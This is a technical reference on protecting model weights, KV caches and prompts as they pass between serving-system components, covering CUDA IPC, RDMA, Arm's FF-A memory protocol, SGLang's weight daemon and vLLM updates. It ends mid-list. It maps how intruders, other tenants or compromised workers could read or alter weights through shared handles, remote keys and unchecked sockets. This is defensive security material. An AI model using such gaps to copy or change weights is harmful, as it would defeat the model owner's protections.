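# Access control and secure transfer of model weights between the components of a serving system

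## What moves inside a serving system, and who might take it

A serving system is the programs and machines that run a trained large language model to answer requests. The model has an architecture, which fixes the order and layout of the mathematical operations, and weights, the learned numbers those operations use. Whoever has both can run the model. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, and a serving system has good engineering reasons to keep moving them from storage into GPU memory, from one process to another, and from a training cluster to machines that are already answering users. Users' prompts, and the data the model computes from them, travel over many of the same connections.

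In each such movement, called a handover, one component (the sender) makes data available to another (the receiver), with or without copying any bytes. Access control determines which components may read or change which data. Secure transfer means completing a handover without letting anyone else read or change the data.

A large serving system has roughly six kinds of component. The model store holds the weight files, and a loader reads them into GPU memory. A prefill worker processes the whole prompt at once, and a decode worker then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A cache store keeps intermediate results for reuse. If the operator continues to train the model, a trainer pushes new weights to the workers. Besides the text of prompts and answers, the components exchange three kinds of data: the weights; activations, which are the intermediate values a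 model computes while processing an input; and the KV cache, which holds the attention keys and values of tokens already processed so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

| Link | Weights | Activations | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model store to loader | yes | no | no |
| Loader to prefill and decode workers | yes | no | no |
| Running worker to newly started worker | yes | no | no |
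| Prefill worker to decode worker | no | sometimes, for the last token | yes |
| GPU to GPU inside one model | no | yes | not usually |
| Workers to cache store and back | no | no | yes |
| Trainer to workers | yes | no | no |

### Loading a model

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so storing a model at lower precision makes it smaller. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 TB. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a deployment guide for a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, lists 4.45 TiB of weights at two bytes per parameter, 2.27 TiB at one byte and 1.32 TiB in a four-bit format (1 TiB is about 1.1 TB). The four-bit version is less than a third the size of the two-byte version but is still a complete, runnable model, so it is the easiest of the three to steal.

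Loading usually starts in cloud storage. H Company's *Introducing Holo4* describes the common sequence, in which the system copies the weights from Amazon's S3 storage to the local machine and the serving engine then moves them into GPU memory. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) reports timings for the second step, using the open-source serving engine SGLang to load Ling-2.6-1T, a model of about 1 TB. Eight processes, one per GPU, each read their files from a local disk, keep their GPU's slice of the model, convert the numbers to their final low-precision form and rearrange them for the hardware. Each GPU ends up with about 120 GB, or 960 GB in all. The slowest process took 495 seconds, out of a total startup time of about 527 seconds.

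Most of the later handovers are attempts to avoid those eight minutes, and understanding them requires knowing how the operating system normally isolates processes. It gives each process its own set of virtual addresses and keeps a map from these to physical memory. A process cannot address memory that is not in its map. GPU memory, which is separate from the machine's main memory, works in a similar way, with NVIDIA's driver keeping the map. Addresses can also be reserved before any physical memory is assigned to them. NVIDIA describes a standby engine that does this for its KV cache and obtains the memory only when it takes over from the active engine.

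CUDA IPC is NVIDIA's mechanism for deliberately sharing GPU memory between processes despite this isolation. The process that allocated the memory exports a handle, a token that lets another process map that memory into its own address space. In the design that LMSYS describes, a small permanent process loads the weights once and keeps them. When an engine crashes and restarts, it collects the handles and maps the existing weights without moving them, which cuts the 495 seconds to about 0.63. Both processes can then access the same physical memory, so the isolation between them no longer covers it.

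Weights can also come from another machine. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) presents a method for loading a new instance's weights directly from the GPU memory of a running instance, with no copy on local disk. This makes every running worker a possible source of the full weights, so guarding the model store alone is no longer enough.

### Answering a request

*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) explains that prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, whereas decode spends its time reading memory, because every new token requires a pass over the model's parameters and the stored attention history (the KV cache). Operators therefore often put the two phases on separate GPUs, which *ARK* (2026) calls common practice. The KV cache then has to cross a network before the answer can continue.

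Serving systems usually transfer weights between machines using remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The machine that exposes the memory first registers a region with its card, which produces a remote key. A peer that presents the key and an address can then access the region. An extension called GPUDirect lets the card access GPU memory as well.

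Licker, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *fabric-lib*, describe how a request travels through a production system at Perplexity AI:

1. A scheduler picks a prefill worker and a decode worker, and forwards the request to the decode worker.
2. The decode worker sets aside memory for the KV cache and sends the request on to the prefill worker, with a list of the places where the results should go.
3. The prefill worker processes the prompt. As it finishes each layer of the model, it writes that layer's keys and values directly into the decode worker's memory.
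4. It adds any further context, such as the activations for the last token, which some methods of faster decoding use.
5. The decode worker, which has worked out beforehand how many writes to expect, counts them as they arrive and starts generating once the count is complete.

Here the prefill worker needs permission to write into the decode worker's memory. In other systems, the decode worker reads from the prefill worker's memory instead. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), vLLM's connector works this way, pulling the cache after prefill has finished. A compromised worker could overwrite a neighbour's memory in the first design and read it in the second, although both send the same data over the same link.

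How many bytes cross depends on the model. For ordinary attention the formula is:

KV cache per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 stands for one key and one value. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) states that MiniMax's M2 uses full attention in all its layers, so the formula applies to it. The model's configuration file on Hugging Face lists 62 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. That makes 2 × 62 × 8 × 128 = 126,976 values per token, or about 254 kB at two bytes per value. At the model's maximum context of 196,608 tokens, the cache reaches 49.9 GB. The model's 229.9 billion parameters take about 230 GB at one byte each, so the cache for one full-length conversation can take up more than a fifth as much memory as the model. Storing the cache at one byte per value halves its size.

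The configuration file is a safer source for the head dimension than the common shortcut of dividing the model's hidden size by its number of attention heads. For M2, the shortcut gives 3,072 / 48 = 64, half the real value. The cache-size formula also overstates the cache of many newer models. In Qwen3.8, only 23 of the 92 layers run full attention, and the others keep a state of constant size, according to the vLLM guide. DeepSeek-V4.1 keeps an eight-bit cache of only the latest 128 positions in each layer and a compressed four-bit record of older text, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026).

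Activations are small by comparison, though they move constantly. M2 is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. When the experts sit on different GPUs, the token's activations must travel to those GPUs and back. The activation vector for one token has 3,072 values, or 6,144 bytes at two bytes each. Sending eight copies in each of 62 layers produces at most about 3 MB of outgoing traffic per token, about twelve times the size of the token's KV cache. However, the system overwrites activations almost immediately, while it deliberately keeps the KV cache.

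A serving system may keep the cache for a long time and in several places. LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) describes external stores from which workers fetch the cache for previously processed text. *A Photonic-CXL Memory Appliance for Scalable KV Cache Management in LLM Inference* (2026) reviews early designs that separate prefill from decode. In these designs, the processor first copies the cache from the GPU to a buffer in main memory, the network card sends it from there, and the receiving machine repeats the steps in reverse. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that Mooncake and DeepSeek's system send the full cache at every turn to a decode worker chosen by load, so the cache for a long conversation can pass through the memory of many machines.

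The link from the trainer carries the most data in the least time. In reinforcement learning, workers generate answers with the current model while separate GPUs train the next version, and the workers need the new weights after each training step. Licker and colleagues moved a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 serving GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. Each training GPU writes its part directly into the memory of the serving GPUs by RDMA, without involving the software on the serving side. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) describes a comparable scheme that registers the memory once, at startup. This design is fast because it leaves out any step where the receiver could inspect or refuse an update.

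### Three parties with different secrets

So far the components have had no allegiance. In practice they often belong to different organisations, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties. The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and the architecture from the other two. The data owner, who is the user or the user's employer, wants to hide the prompts and the answers. The service provider runs the machines. It has no comparable secret in this scheme; what it wants is to host the service while assuring the others that it cannot read their weights or data. ("Owner" has a second use, for the component entitled to decide who may access a block of memory and when to free it. Owning the memory does not imply owning what is in it.)

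One party can hold two roles. A company that serves its own model from its own data centre is both model owner and service provider, so only the user's secrets need protecting from the other party. A customer who runs a licensed model on its own premises is both data owner and service provider. This is awkward for the model owner, because the customer completely controls the machine that holds the weights.

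Some program in a serving system has to hold the unencrypted weights and prompt together, because inference needs their actual values. Homomorphic encryption computes on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge that it is not yet mature enough for models of this scale. Their reference design keeps the weights encrypted in storage and decrypts them only inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data unreadable to the machine's operator. The parties can negotiate which program holds the unencrypted weights and prompt, and who can look inside it.

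### Adversaries and harms

An outsider starts with only the access the service gives everyone, such as the ability to submit a prompt, but a flaw could let them use that access to run code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention bugs in the code that parses parameters or user data, and flaws in underlying libraries such as PyTorch. An intruder who runs code inside a worker can access whatever that worker could already reach, including mapped weights, open handles and remote keys, so how much they gain depends on the worker's existing permissions.

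Another tenant is a legitimate customer whose work shares hardware or caches with the victim's. Address maps normally keep the two apart, but data can still leak indirectly through what they share. Noor and colleagues name prompt leakage between tenants and side-channel snooping, in which an attacker infers data from effects such as timing.

Process isolation gives no protection against a privileged operator, because the operator controls the software that maintains the memory maps. An intruder who steals an administrator's account has the same powers as a dishonest operator, including access to the administrative interfaces used to duplicate a machine or rewrite its security policy. Someone with physical access can bypass the software, for example by reading memory chips shortly after cutting the power, or by tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

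The last adversary is a component that was meant to have access but has since come under someone else's control. It could be a prefill worker with a valid remote key, or a loader to which an attacker added code during development. Such a component passes identity and permission checks because its identity and permissions are valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume in their threat model that the attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment. This covers most of the cases above, but a corrupted program inside the environment still defeats the design. Their answer is to let all parties audit the program's source code and confirm that the running version matches it.

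These adversaries can do three kinds of harm, each requiring a different permission. Stealing weights requires read access to them. The model owner bears the loss, which is permanent because revoking the thief's access to the server doesn't affect the copy already taken.

Altering weights requires write access, and the system keeps answering afterwards, but with a different model. A system can also serve bad weights without an attacker. LMSYS warns that weights may map without an error and still produce garbage if the process that prepared them and the engine that maps them ran on different GPU generations or PyTorch versions. Its software therefore first compares a list of settings, which includes the model's path and revision, how it is split across GPUs and the numerical format, and reloads from disk if they differ. The list has no checksum of the weights, so the comparison would not catch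 someone who changed the weights but left the settings alone.

To expose a prompt, an attacker needs read access to its text, or to the activations or KV cache derived from it, which can reveal the text. This requires moving far less data than stealing a model. Sending 1 TB of weights takes 20 seconds at the full rate of a 400 Gbit/s network card, and much longer over a slower connection to the outside. A prompt that fills M2's context is 786 kB if each token ID is stored in four bytes. A limit on outgoing traffic that would delay the theft of weights by months would let that prompt through unnoticed.

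## Copying, moving, lending and sharing

After a handover, the sender may have the same access as before, less, or none. The everyday names for these operations don't reliably indicate which. A computer "moves" a file to another disk by copying it and then deleting the original, while a "transfer" of weights between two workers usually leaves both with the weights. It is more reliable to check who owns the memory afterwards, who can read it, and who can write to it. The owner of the memory does not necessarily own the weights in it.

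| Handover | Who owns the memory afterwards | Who can read it | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Sender owns the original, receiver owns the duplicate | Each its own | Each its own |
| Move | Receiver | Receiver | Receiver |
| Lend | Sender | Receiver, until it gives the memory back | Receiver, if the sender allows it |
| Share | Sender | Both | Sender, receiver, both or neither, as the sender decides |

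Only copying creates a second block of memory, so the receiver's copy stays the same if the sender later changes the original. With sharing, the change immediately affects the weights the receiver reads, so the receiver can check one set of weights and then compute with another.

Reading and writing have separate columns because stealing weights takes only read access, whereas altering them takes write access.

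The table describes memory rather than the data stored in it. A sender that moves a block of memory loses access to that block, but it may have copied the contents elsewhere first. A sender can also erase a block before moving it, so the receiver gets the memory without the data.

### Arm's Firmware Framework

Arm's Firmware Framework (FF-A) defines how isolated pieces of software on an Arm processor exchange messages and memory. The participants, called endpoints, include virtual machines, devices and secure partitions, which run services such as biometric authentication apart from the main operating system. Arm's *FF-A Memory Management Protocol* (2024) lists the permitted starting states, results and errors for every operation, which makes FF-A a good model even though Arm did not design it for GPU servers.

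Each region of memory has exactly one owner, and only the owner can grant access to it or pass on its ownership. Separately from ownership, each endpoint has one of four access states for the region:

- No access: the region is not in the endpoint's address map.
- Exclusive access: the region is in this endpoint's map and in no other.
- Shared access: the region is in this endpoint's map and in at least one other.
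- Lent access: the endpoint has given its access away, so the region is in someone else's map but not in its own.

A trusted component called the relayer keeps these records and edits the address maps. This role falls to the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines), to the manager of the secure partitions, or to both together. A handover between two pieces of software takes three steps:

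1. The sender describes the region to the relayer and names the receivers. The relayer checks that the sender owns the region and that the region is in a suitable state, removes the sender's access if the operation requires it, and returns a 64-bit handle.
2. The sender passes the handle to each receiver in a message.
3. Each receiver presents the handle to the relayer, which checks that the sender named this receiver and then adds the region to its map. Arm calls this step retrieval.

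The handle identifies the region but does not grant access to it. An endpoint that obtained another endpoint's handle would fail the check in the third step.

| Operation | Sender before | Sender after | Receiver after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate | Owner, exclusive access | Not owner, no access | Owner, exclusive access |
| Lend to one receiver | Owner, exclusive access or none | Owner, lent access | Exclusive access |
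| Lend to several receivers | Owner, exclusive access or none | Owner, lent access | Shared access |
| Share | Owner, exclusive access | Owner, shared access | Shared access |
| Relinquish (by the receiver) | Owner, lent or shared access | Unchanged | No access |
| Reclaim (by the owner) | Owner, lent or shared access, and no receiver still has access | Owner, with the access it had originally | No access |

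This reference uses "moving" for what FF-A calls donating. FF-A has no copy operation and does not need one, because an endpoint that can read a region and has its own memory can copy the contents without a request to the relayer.

A donation has exactly one receiver, and the relayer refuses it unless the owner has exclusive access. When the relayer removes the region from the sender's map, it must also remove access from any device assigned to the sender that can access memory directly. Between the first step and the third, neither endpoint can use the region. Arm's document is inconsistent about who owns the region during that time. A diagram shows the sender no longer owning it, but the list of the relayer's duties keeps the sender as owner until the receiver retrieves it. The list makes more sense, because every region must have an owner, and only an owner may reclaim a region, which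 the sender can still do to cancel the donation.

In an unusual form of lending, the owner never had access to the memory. Arm's example is a pool of secure memory that belongs to an ordinary operating system. The operating system cannot read the pool, but it can lend parts of it to a secure component that handles protected video. Arm added this form in July 2021, according to the release history in Arm (2024). Under the earlier rules in Arm (2020), an owner had access to its memory unless it had granted another component exclusive access. A model owner would want the same arrangement with a service provider, so that the provider could decide which process gets the memory but could not read the weights in it.

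When lending or sharing memory, the owner sets each receiver's permission, so one can have read-only access while another can also write. When sharing, the owner can also request a different permission in its own map. An owner donating memory to a software receiver cannot set the receiver's permission, because the receiver is about to become the owner. FF-A also forbids some transfers, such as a secure partition donating or lending secure memory to an endpoint outside the secure world.

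#### Getting the memory back

To reclaim memory it has lent or shared, the owner first asks every receiver to relinquish it. When a receiver does so, the relayer removes the region from that receiver's map. The owner can reclaim the region once every receiver has relinquished it, and the relayer denies any earlier request to reclaim it.

Some relayers let a receiver retrieve the same region several times, but the receiver must then relinquish it the same number of times before the relayer removes it. A receiver may also retrieve a region again after relinquishing it, as long as the owner has not reclaimed it. Xen Project's *[PATCH v6 9/9] xen/arm* (2022), which added memory sharing to the Xen hypervisor, leaves the check on reclaiming to the manager of the secure partitions, which Xen's code does not control.

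An FF-A owner can therefore request its memory back but cannot seize it, so a receiver that hangs or refuses to cooperate keeps its access. This rule prevents receivers from losing memory in the middle of a computation, but it works poorly when an attacker controls the receiver and the owner wants to end access without asking. If a receiver crashes, however, the relayer takes over its access.

#### When the relayer erases memory

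By default, the contents of a region go with it. Either side can ask the relayer to overwrite the region with zeros at certain points:

- A sender that donates or lends a region can have it zeroed after losing its own access and before the receiver gains any.
- A receiver can refuse to retrieve a donated or lent region unless the sender asked for zeroing.
- A receiver of lent memory can have it zeroed after relinquishing it, and can request in advance that the same happen if it crashes.
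- An owner can have the region zeroed at the moment it reclaims it.

An endpoint with read-only access cannot request zeroing, and the relayer zeroes a region only when no other component has it mapped. Shared memory therefore keeps its contents until the owner reclaims it. If several receivers borrow a region, a zeroing request from any one of them is enough, and the relayer zeroes the region after unmapping it from all of them.

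A sender moving weights has to leave the zeroing option off, or the receiver will get a block of the right size filled with zeros. A receiver about to put a user's prompt into borrowed memory should ask for zeroing when it finishes.

### What it costs to take away the sender's access

FF-A changes permissions with every handover. In the 1990s, operating-system researchers studied the overhead of such changes because copying data had become too slow and the obvious alternative was to edit address maps.

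*Fbufs* (Druschel and Peterson, 1993) studied data travelling from a network card to an application. The data may pass through a device driver and several layers of network software, each in its own isolated address space. Copying at every boundary could not keep up with networks approaching 1 Gbit/s. Remapping avoids the copy by making the same physical pages appear in the receiver's address space.

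Passing a page back and forth between two processes took a measured 22 microseconds per page on a DecStation 5000/200, a workstation of the period. Real traffic flows one way, so the source keeps allocating new pages and the final receiver keeps freeing them. The system may also have to clear each new page so that its old contents don't leak. With this extra work, the expected time was 42 to 99 microseconds per page, depending on how much of each page needed clearing. A path with two boundary crossings required six page-table updates for every page. Three of these could also require work on the processor's caches, including its stored address translations. Skipping that work would be a security risk, because a sender could keep using an old translation after the kernel had changed the page table.

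The timings are long out of date, but the work still grows with the number of pages. One GPU's 120 GB share of the weights in the LMSYS example would fill about 29 million pages of 4 KB, or about 57,000 pages of 2 MB. Removing access takes less work with larger pages but is less precise, because the system can only hand over whole pages, including anything else stored on them.

Druschel and Peterson noticed that most layers only read the data, so they reduced the overhead by making the buffers, called fbufs, immutable after handover. The originator fills a buffer, and when it hands the buffer over, the system removes its write permission but keeps its read permission. Since nobody can then change the buffer, each side can treat the single copy as its own. Moving such a buffer is no faster than sharing it, so they saw no performance reason to offer moves.

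A system can remove the sender's write access at every handover or wait until a receiver asks. Waiting is safe if the sender is trusted, as the kernel is, or if the receiver passes the data on without interpreting it. In the second case, an application that alters its outgoing message partway through corrupts only that message. A receiver that interprets the data, however, could crash if the data changes at the wrong moment. For the same reason, the system should remove the sender's write access to a weight file in shared memory before a loader starts parsing it.

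Some earlier systems avoided the overhead of remapping by never taking access away. DEC's Firefly computer had a pool of buffers that every address space could permanently read and write. Druschel and Peterson point out that this compromises both protection and security.

*Effects of Buffering Semantics on I/O Performance* (1996) classifies the ways applications and the operating system can pass data to each other. Brustoloni and Steenkiste built a framework, Genie, that lets an application choose any of them. They also introduced emulated copy, which has the same programming interface and integrity guarantees as an ordinary copy but avoids much of the physical copying. During output, emulated copy uses a temporary form of copy-on-write. In copy-on-write, the system lets both sides read the same pages but withholds permission to write, and it makes a physical copy only if one side tries to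 change something.

Brustoloni and Steenkiste concluded that systems with copying interfaces, such as Unix, could switch to emulated copy without changing applications and perform about as well as with any other method in the taxonomy. If that holds for serving systems, speed is a weak reason to let the sender change data that the receiver is using. However, the result is based on 1996 hardware and concerns transfers between an application and the operating system on one machine.

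Both papers mainly address tampering, and neither fbufs nor emulated copy is designed to stop the sender from reading what it has sent. That was reasonable for network data, which the sender had usually just produced or received, but it is less reasonable for model weights, because an intruder could steal them from a sender that keeps read access. Preventing this means accepting the overhead of removing all of the sender's access, including read access.

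L4, a family of small operating-system kernels that Jochen Liedtke began in the 1990s, offers both options. A process can map a page to another process, which shares it so that both can use it, or grant the page, which removes it from the granting process's own address space. A process can also unmap a page, which removes it from every address space that received it from that process, directly or through others. Unlike reclaiming under FF-A, unmapping doesn't depend on the receivers' cooperation, since a process that accepts a mapped page also accepts that it may lose it. But the kernel has to keep track of who passed each page to whom, and to withdraw a widely distributed page it must visit every address space that received it.

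### Classifying the transfers in a serving system

The common methods of moving weights and caches fall into place as follows:

- Loading from storage is a copy, since the file stays where it was.
- A network broadcast makes one copy for each receiver, and the sender keeps the original.
- An RDMA write copies data into memory that belongs to the receiver but that the sender can write.
- CUDA IPC is a share, because both processes have the same GPU memory mapped.

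Sending weights does not remove them from the sender. A system that needs to move or lend weights has to remove access in a separate step, and someone has to check that the access was removed.

It helps to name the block of memory when describing an RDMA write, because the write involves both copying and sharing. It copies data from the sender's source buffer to the receiver's destination buffer, which are different blocks with different owners. The destination buffer is also shared for as long as the sender's permission lasts, because the receiver owns it and both sides can change it.

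### Hard cases

#### A move carried out as copy and delete

Two machines that do not share physical memory can only approximate a move, because neither can map the other's memory into its own address space. The receiver copies the data, and the sender then deletes the original. Until the deletion succeeds, both machines hold a copy. Freeing the sender's memory is not enough, because the old contents can remain there until something overwrites them.

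An interrupted copy-and-delete may leave both sides with the data, whereas an interrupted FF-A donation leaves nobody with access until the region's owner reclaims it, because the relayer removes the sender's access before the receiver gains any. Copy-and-delete is therefore safer for an operator who worries mainly about losing the only copy of a file, but worse for a model owner who wants to limit how many places hold the weights. Such an owner should assume the source machine still holds the weights until someone has confirmed their deletion, which the receiver cannot do from its own side.

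#### A move while a third process has the memory mapped

Suppose a process shares a block of weights with a monitoring tool, then passes ownership to a new worker and gives up its own access. The monitoring tool can still read the weights and may be able to change them. This transfer is not a move, because a move by definition leaves only the receiver able to read and write the memory. The worker is in effect sharing the weights with the monitoring tool, and may have no information about that share.

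Under FF-A this cannot happen, because an owner cannot donate memory while sharing access to it. The tool would first have to relinquish the memory, and the sender would then have to reclaim it. L4 allows it. If process A maps a page to process B, and B then grants it to process C, B loses the page while A and C can both use it. A grant is therefore a move only if no process other than the granter had the page.

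The third party can also be a device. If a network card still has the memory registered, the machine at the other end may be able to read or write it even though no other process on the server has it mapped. Checking only processes would miss this access. FF-A covers it by requiring the relayer to cut off the sender's devices.

#### Memory lent to several receivers

An owner might lend one set of weights to four workers at once. This is a loan because the owner loses access, but the workers share the memory among themselves. If one of them can write, it can change the weights the others are using, so no worker should assume that a value it has checked will stay the same. Giving all four read-only access prevents this, although any of them could still copy the weights.

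FF-A guards against a receiver mistaking shared memory for exclusive memory. Each receiver must list all the others and their permissions when it retrieves the region, and the relayer compares this list with the one the owner supplied. Arm made this check optional, so a receiver can set a flag asking to skip it, and what happens next depends on the relayer. Getting the memory back also becomes harder as the number of receivers grows, because the owner must wait for all of them. A single worker that stops responding can hold up the other three and the owner indefinitely.

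### Revocation cannot recall a copy

Revocation means ending a component's ability to use data or memory that it could use before. If an owner lends weights to a worker with read-only permission, learns that an intruder controls the worker, and removes the worker's access at once, the intruder may still have the weights.

1. A component with read access can obtain the actual bytes.
2. The component can also write somewhere else, either in memory of its own or over a connection.
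3. It can therefore make a copy outside the memory that it borrowed.
4. Revocation changes who can use the borrowed memory, and has no effect on any other memory.
5. So a copy made before the revocation remains available afterwards.

Premise 1 is hard to avoid in a serving system as long as homomorphic encryption remains too immature for large models.

Premise 2 leaves more room for a defence. A worker has to write its answers and KV cache somewhere, but the operator can restrict where it writes and how much it can send out. The operator has to set these restrictions before the worker gets the weights, and enforce them at a boundary the intruder doesn't control, such as a separate machine that limits outgoing traffic.

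The step from premise 3 to the conclusion assumes that the owner has no power over the copy, which is usually true. The relayer in FF-A records which endpoints have a region mapped and how often they have retrieved it, but not what they do with the bytes. An owner that reclaims the region therefore cannot tell from these records whether or where a copy exists. If the owner also asks for zeroing, the relayer erases only the region the owner lent.

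Destroying an encryption key makes every copy of the encrypted file useless, including copies the owner doesn't know about. This gets round premise 4 against people who copied the file but never had the key. It does not work against the worker in the example, which needed the decrypted weights to do its job and could have saved them.

Revoking access quickly can still help, because the intruder may have sent out only part of a large model by then, and part of a model is usually worth less than the whole. It does little to protect a prompt, which is much smaller. Revocation also keeps the worker from reading anything the owner later puts into that memory. If the system updates its weights after every training step, the intruder's copy would soon be out of date.

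The argument applies only to reading. If the worker also had write access, revocation would stop it from altering the weights further, and the owner could restore them from a trusted copy. The owner has no equivalent way to undo a read, so after an incident it has to treat every component that had read access as a possible holder of the data, even if that component has since returned the memory.

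## Who owns the weights after a handover

The word "owner" covers several rights, and a serving system can give them to different components. It helps to ask about five of them separately:

- Read: use the data, which in practice includes being able to copy it.
- Change: write new values into the memory.
- Pass on: give another component access, or make it the new owner.
- Free: end the allocation, so that the memory can hold something else.
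- Take back: end another component's access without its cooperation.

By this definition, even an FF-A owner cannot take memory back, because it has to wait for the receivers to relinquish it. Whether anything enforces a right also matters. Hardware or the operating system may stop a component from writing to memory, or the component's programmers may simply have written it not to.

Three systems divide these rights differently. SGLang's Weight Cache Daemon, described by LMSYS, is a permanent process that keeps weights in GPU memory while engines restart. With vLLM's IPC Engine, a trainer shares new weights with an inference worker on the same GPU. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes ByteExpress, ByteDance's software for passing data from the network to application threads.

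| Right | Weight Cache Daemon | vLLM weight update | ByteExpress receive buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Daemon and engines | Trainer and worker | Any thread in the process |
| Change | Daemon and engines | Trainer and worker, though the trainer must wait for the worker | Any thread, though only the holder should |
| Pass on | Daemon | Trainer | Application thread holding the buffer |
| Free | Nobody alone | Trainer, once the update has ended | Application thread holding the buffer |
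| Take back | Only by stopping the engine | Only by stopping the worker | Not part of the design |

### SGLang's Weight Cache Daemon

The daemon, which LMSYS announced in August 2026, runs as one process per GPU. An engine gets its weights in five steps:

1. The daemon loads its GPU's slice of the model from disk in the usual way and keeps it in GPU memory.
2. It exports a CUDA IPC handle for every parameter and buffer in the model, and records the settings it used.
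3. A new engine sets up the model on PyTorch's "meta device", which gives each tensor (an array of numbers) a shape and a type but no memory.
4. The engine connects to the daemon through a Unix socket, a channel between processes on one machine, and compares its own settings with the daemon's.
5. If they match, the engine maps the memory behind each handle and points its empty tensors there, without copying any weights.

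For Ling-2.6-1T, loading time drops from about 495 seconds to 0.63, which brings total startup down to about 32 seconds. Another table in the same post lists 405 to 411 seconds for loading this model from disk, so loading is somewhere between 640 and 790 times faster. The daemon's first load is as slow as before.

A handle covers only the numbers in memory. Some quantisation methods (ways of storing weights at lower precision) also keep information in Python objects, and an engine that mapped only the numbers would compute wrong answers without reporting an error. The daemon therefore rejects any method that LMSYS has not verified. So far it accepts unquantised weights and one eight-bit format.

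Neither the daemon nor an engine can free the weights alone, because CUDA counts the references to the memory. LMSYS's description implies the following:

| Event | Engines already running | The weights in GPU memory | New engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engine exits | Others continue | Stay | Map them in under a second |
| The daemon crashes | Continue with the mapped weights | Stay while an engine uses them | Cannot map weights until a new daemon is ready |
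| The daemon restarts | Continue with the old weights | Old ones stay, and the daemon loads a second copy | Connect to the new daemon |
| The daemon and all engines exit | None | CUDA frees the memory | Need a full load from disk |

If an operator stops the daemon to protect the weights, new engines can't get them, but an intruder in a running engine still has access.

Restarting the daemon could also exhaust GPU memory. LMSYS warns that this would happen if an engine loaded its own copy of the weights from disk while the daemon held another. A restarted daemon would presumably face the same limit if it loaded a new copy while an old engine was still using the first.

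#### Who may request a handle

Step 4 compares settings such as the model's revision and numerical format, which are not secrets, so the comparison is not an access check. LMSYS describes no check on who is making the request, and the project's roadmap lists "security hardening" as future work.

The remaining protection is the operating system's control over who can connect to the socket. On Linux, a Unix socket usually appears as a file with ordinary file permissions. If every service on a machine runs under the same user account, these permissions can't let a serving engine connect while blocking a logging tool. The daemon could fix this by using the operating system to identify the user and process at the other end of the socket, and sending handles only to engines on an approved list.

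### What CUDA lets the sender control

CUDA has two interfaces for sharing GPU memory between processes, and both use handles. NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication* calls the older one "legacy". The newer one is part of CUDA's virtual memory management, which separates physical memory from the addresses a process uses to access it.

#### Read-only access

Neither interface lets a sender give a receiver read-only access. Hackage's *Foreign CUDA Driver IPC Marshal*, which documents a Haskell library for CUDA, describes a single option for opening a handle through the legacy interface. That option concerns access between GPUs, not write permission.

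With the newer interface, the receiver imports the handle, reserves a range of addresses, maps the memory there and sets the access rights. Its programs cannot use the memory until it sets those rights. The receiver can choose CUDA's read-only setting to protect the weights from its own accidental writes, but the sender cannot specify an access setting when it exports the memory. According to NVIDIA's driver reference, *Virtual Memory Management*, the export function's flags are reserved for future use and must be zero.

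This weakens one of LMSYS's proposed uses for its daemon, running an online service and a low-priority batch job on the same GPU with a single set of weights. An intruder in the batch job could change the weights that the online service uses. Periodically checking the weights against a checksum would detect such a change but not prevent it. Services that don't trust each other are safer with separate copies, although these use up the memory that sharing would save.

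#### Revocation and freeing

None of the 14 memory management functions in the driver reference removes another process's mapping. The unmapping function works only on the caller's own addresses. If the sender releases its handle, CUDA keeps the memory until every process has unmapped it and released its own references. This agrees with LMSYS's claim that engines survive a daemon crash.

The legacy interface offers less assurance. When a process closes a handle, CUDA removes that process's mapping once its use count reaches zero, leaving the original memory and other receivers' mappings unchanged, according to Docs.rs' *Function rcudnn::cudaIpcCloseMemHandle*. If the sender frees the memory before the receiver closes its handle, the result is undefined, according to another Rust library's documentation on Docs.rs. The receiver might crash or keep reading, so freeing the memory does not reliably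 revoke access. LMSYS does not specify which interface its daemon uses, so an operator should test whether the engines survive a daemon crash before relying on them to do so.

The dependable way to end a receiver's access is to stop the receiving process, but the component that allocated the memory may not have the authority to do so.

#### Passing a handle on

NVIDIA leaves it to the application to deliver handles, which it can do through a socket, shared memory or a file, so the application has to protect them in transit. On Windows, the sender must attach security attributes that define which processes may receive the allocation.

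For GPUs in different machines connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect, the newer interface adds a check based on isolation channels, called IMEX channels, which an administrator creates. A process can import a handle only if it has access to the same channel as the sender. The *Virtual Memory Management* chapter of NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide describes this isolation as user-based. All of a user's processes can share memory through a channel that the user may access. To keep two services apart, an operator has to run them under different users and give each user a separate channel.

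The legacy interface can also share memory beyond the exported allocation. CUDA may carve several allocations out of one larger block, and exporting any of them shares the whole block. A trainer that exports one weight tensor could therefore expose other data stored beside it. NVIDIA recommends sharing only allocations whose size is a multiple of 2 MiB. PyTorch's allocator can also place several tensors in one CUDA allocation, in which case rounding up the size of one tensor does not keep the others from being shared.

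### vLLM's weight updates

The daemon shares its weights for as long as an engine runs, whereas vLLM's trainer shares them only during an update. The trainer places each full tensor on the GPU and exports a handle. The worker uses the handle to map that memory and copies the new values into its own model, after which the trainer can free the memory on its side. According to vLLM, the full model has to fit in GPU memory on both sides at once by default.

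During the update, the trainer is still able to free or change the memory, and the result is correct only if it does neither too early. vLLM gives two rules:

- Keep every exported tensor alive until the call that finishes the update has returned. Otherwise the worker's addresses could point to memory that no longer holds the weights.
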